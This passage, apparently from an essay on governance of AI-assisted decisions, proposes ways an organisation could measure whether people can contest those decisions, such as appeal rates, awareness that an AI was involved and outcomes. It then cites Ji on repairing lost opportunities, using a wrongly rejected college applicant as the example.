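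Besides measuring its reviewers' accuracy, an organisation could measure this side of oversight by recording how many people understood that an AI was involved, how many challenged a decision, how long they waited and how often they won. Few appeals might mean that the decisions were good or that people had given up, so the organisation would also need to contact a sample of those who did not appeal. Winning an appeal may not be enough. If a college overturns a wrongful rejection after the course has begun, the applicant has still lost a year. Ji argues that institutions should acknowledge and repair such lost alternatives, which here could mean holding a place for the following year and compensating the applicant for the delay.
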